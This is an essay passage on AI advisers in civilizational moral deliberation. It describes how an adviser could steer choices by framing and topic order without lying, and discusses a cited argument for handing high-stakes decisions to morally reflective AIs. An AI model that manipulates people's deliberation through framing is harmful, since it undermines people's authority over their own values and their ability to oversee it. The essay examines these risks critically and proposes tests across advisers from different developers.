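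AI systems would probably take part in deliberation about humanity's future. MacAskill's *Better Futures* includes "deliberative AI" among the actions that could help improve that future. But an AI adviser could steer the deliberation without lying. If people were considering whether to create enormous numbers of digital minds, the adviser could present this as a chance to bring trillions of happy lives into existence, or as a decision to let something else replace humanity. The order of topics might also matter, since even professional philosophers' judgments about moral cases depended on which case they read first.

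Training people to resist such frames would be difficult because the trainees would get no feedback. Players of a debiasing game learn within seconds whether they chose the right test, and a patient may at least learn how her operation turned out. Nobody can look up whether a civilization chose the right values, and people who live with the results may approve of them only because they grew up with those values. Competition between groups may have provided some feedback in the past. A comment on *decoupling deliberation from competition* raises the possibility that human deliberation progressed as far as it did only because of competitive pressure, and that few people know how to deliberate well without it.

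A rule requiring advisers to correct framing would work no better, because nobody agrees on a neutral frame to restore. With the oil pipeline, people share at least some values by which to judge whether an account leaves out something important, but here they are deliberating about the values themselves. Even describing the question as "how to do the most good" favors people who think that good is something to maximize. An adviser could still correct some equivalence frames in the usual way, such as a 1% chance of extinction and a 99% chance of survival, but that would leave most of its influence untouched.

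#### Should AI do the reflecting?

One response is to rely much less on human judgment. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, argues in the guest post *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems once these are aligned, coherent and well-tested. The blogger wants the systems to consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, and thinks this would be much better than locking in today's values. This would be epistemic paternalism on a very large scale. One argument for it is that people who deliberated without AI would still be susceptible to framing and might settle on worse values than a more thoughtful system would.

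It is unclear what "well-tested" could mean for a moral adviser. An auditor can test whether a system's moral conclusions stay the same across equivalent descriptions of the same case, and a system that failed would be a poor choice of adviser. But a system could pass and still have reached its conclusions because its training stressed some considerations over others. People who could not judge its moral reasoning would have to trust the developers who trained it, or another AI system with similar training.

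*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* raises doubts that apply with or without AI, including whether a long period of reflection could last and whether it would identify the best future. A partial test would have several groups deliberate separately, with advisers that come from different developers and introduce the question in different ways. If the groups reached different conclusions, this would suggest that the starting frame or the adviser still mattered, and would be a reason to keep deliberating. Agreement would be more reassuring, though the advisers might have led every group to the same conclusion because they all learned from similar text.

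A hospital that discovers a faulty adviser can at least protect its next patients, but a civilization may get only one chance. MacAskill's *Better Futures* also discusses explicitly temporary commitments, which could be valuable here even if nobody can identify a neutral frame. If a decision about settling space expired after a fixed period, people would have a chance to discover what an adviser had left out, provided the decision had not already changed who was around to reconsider it.
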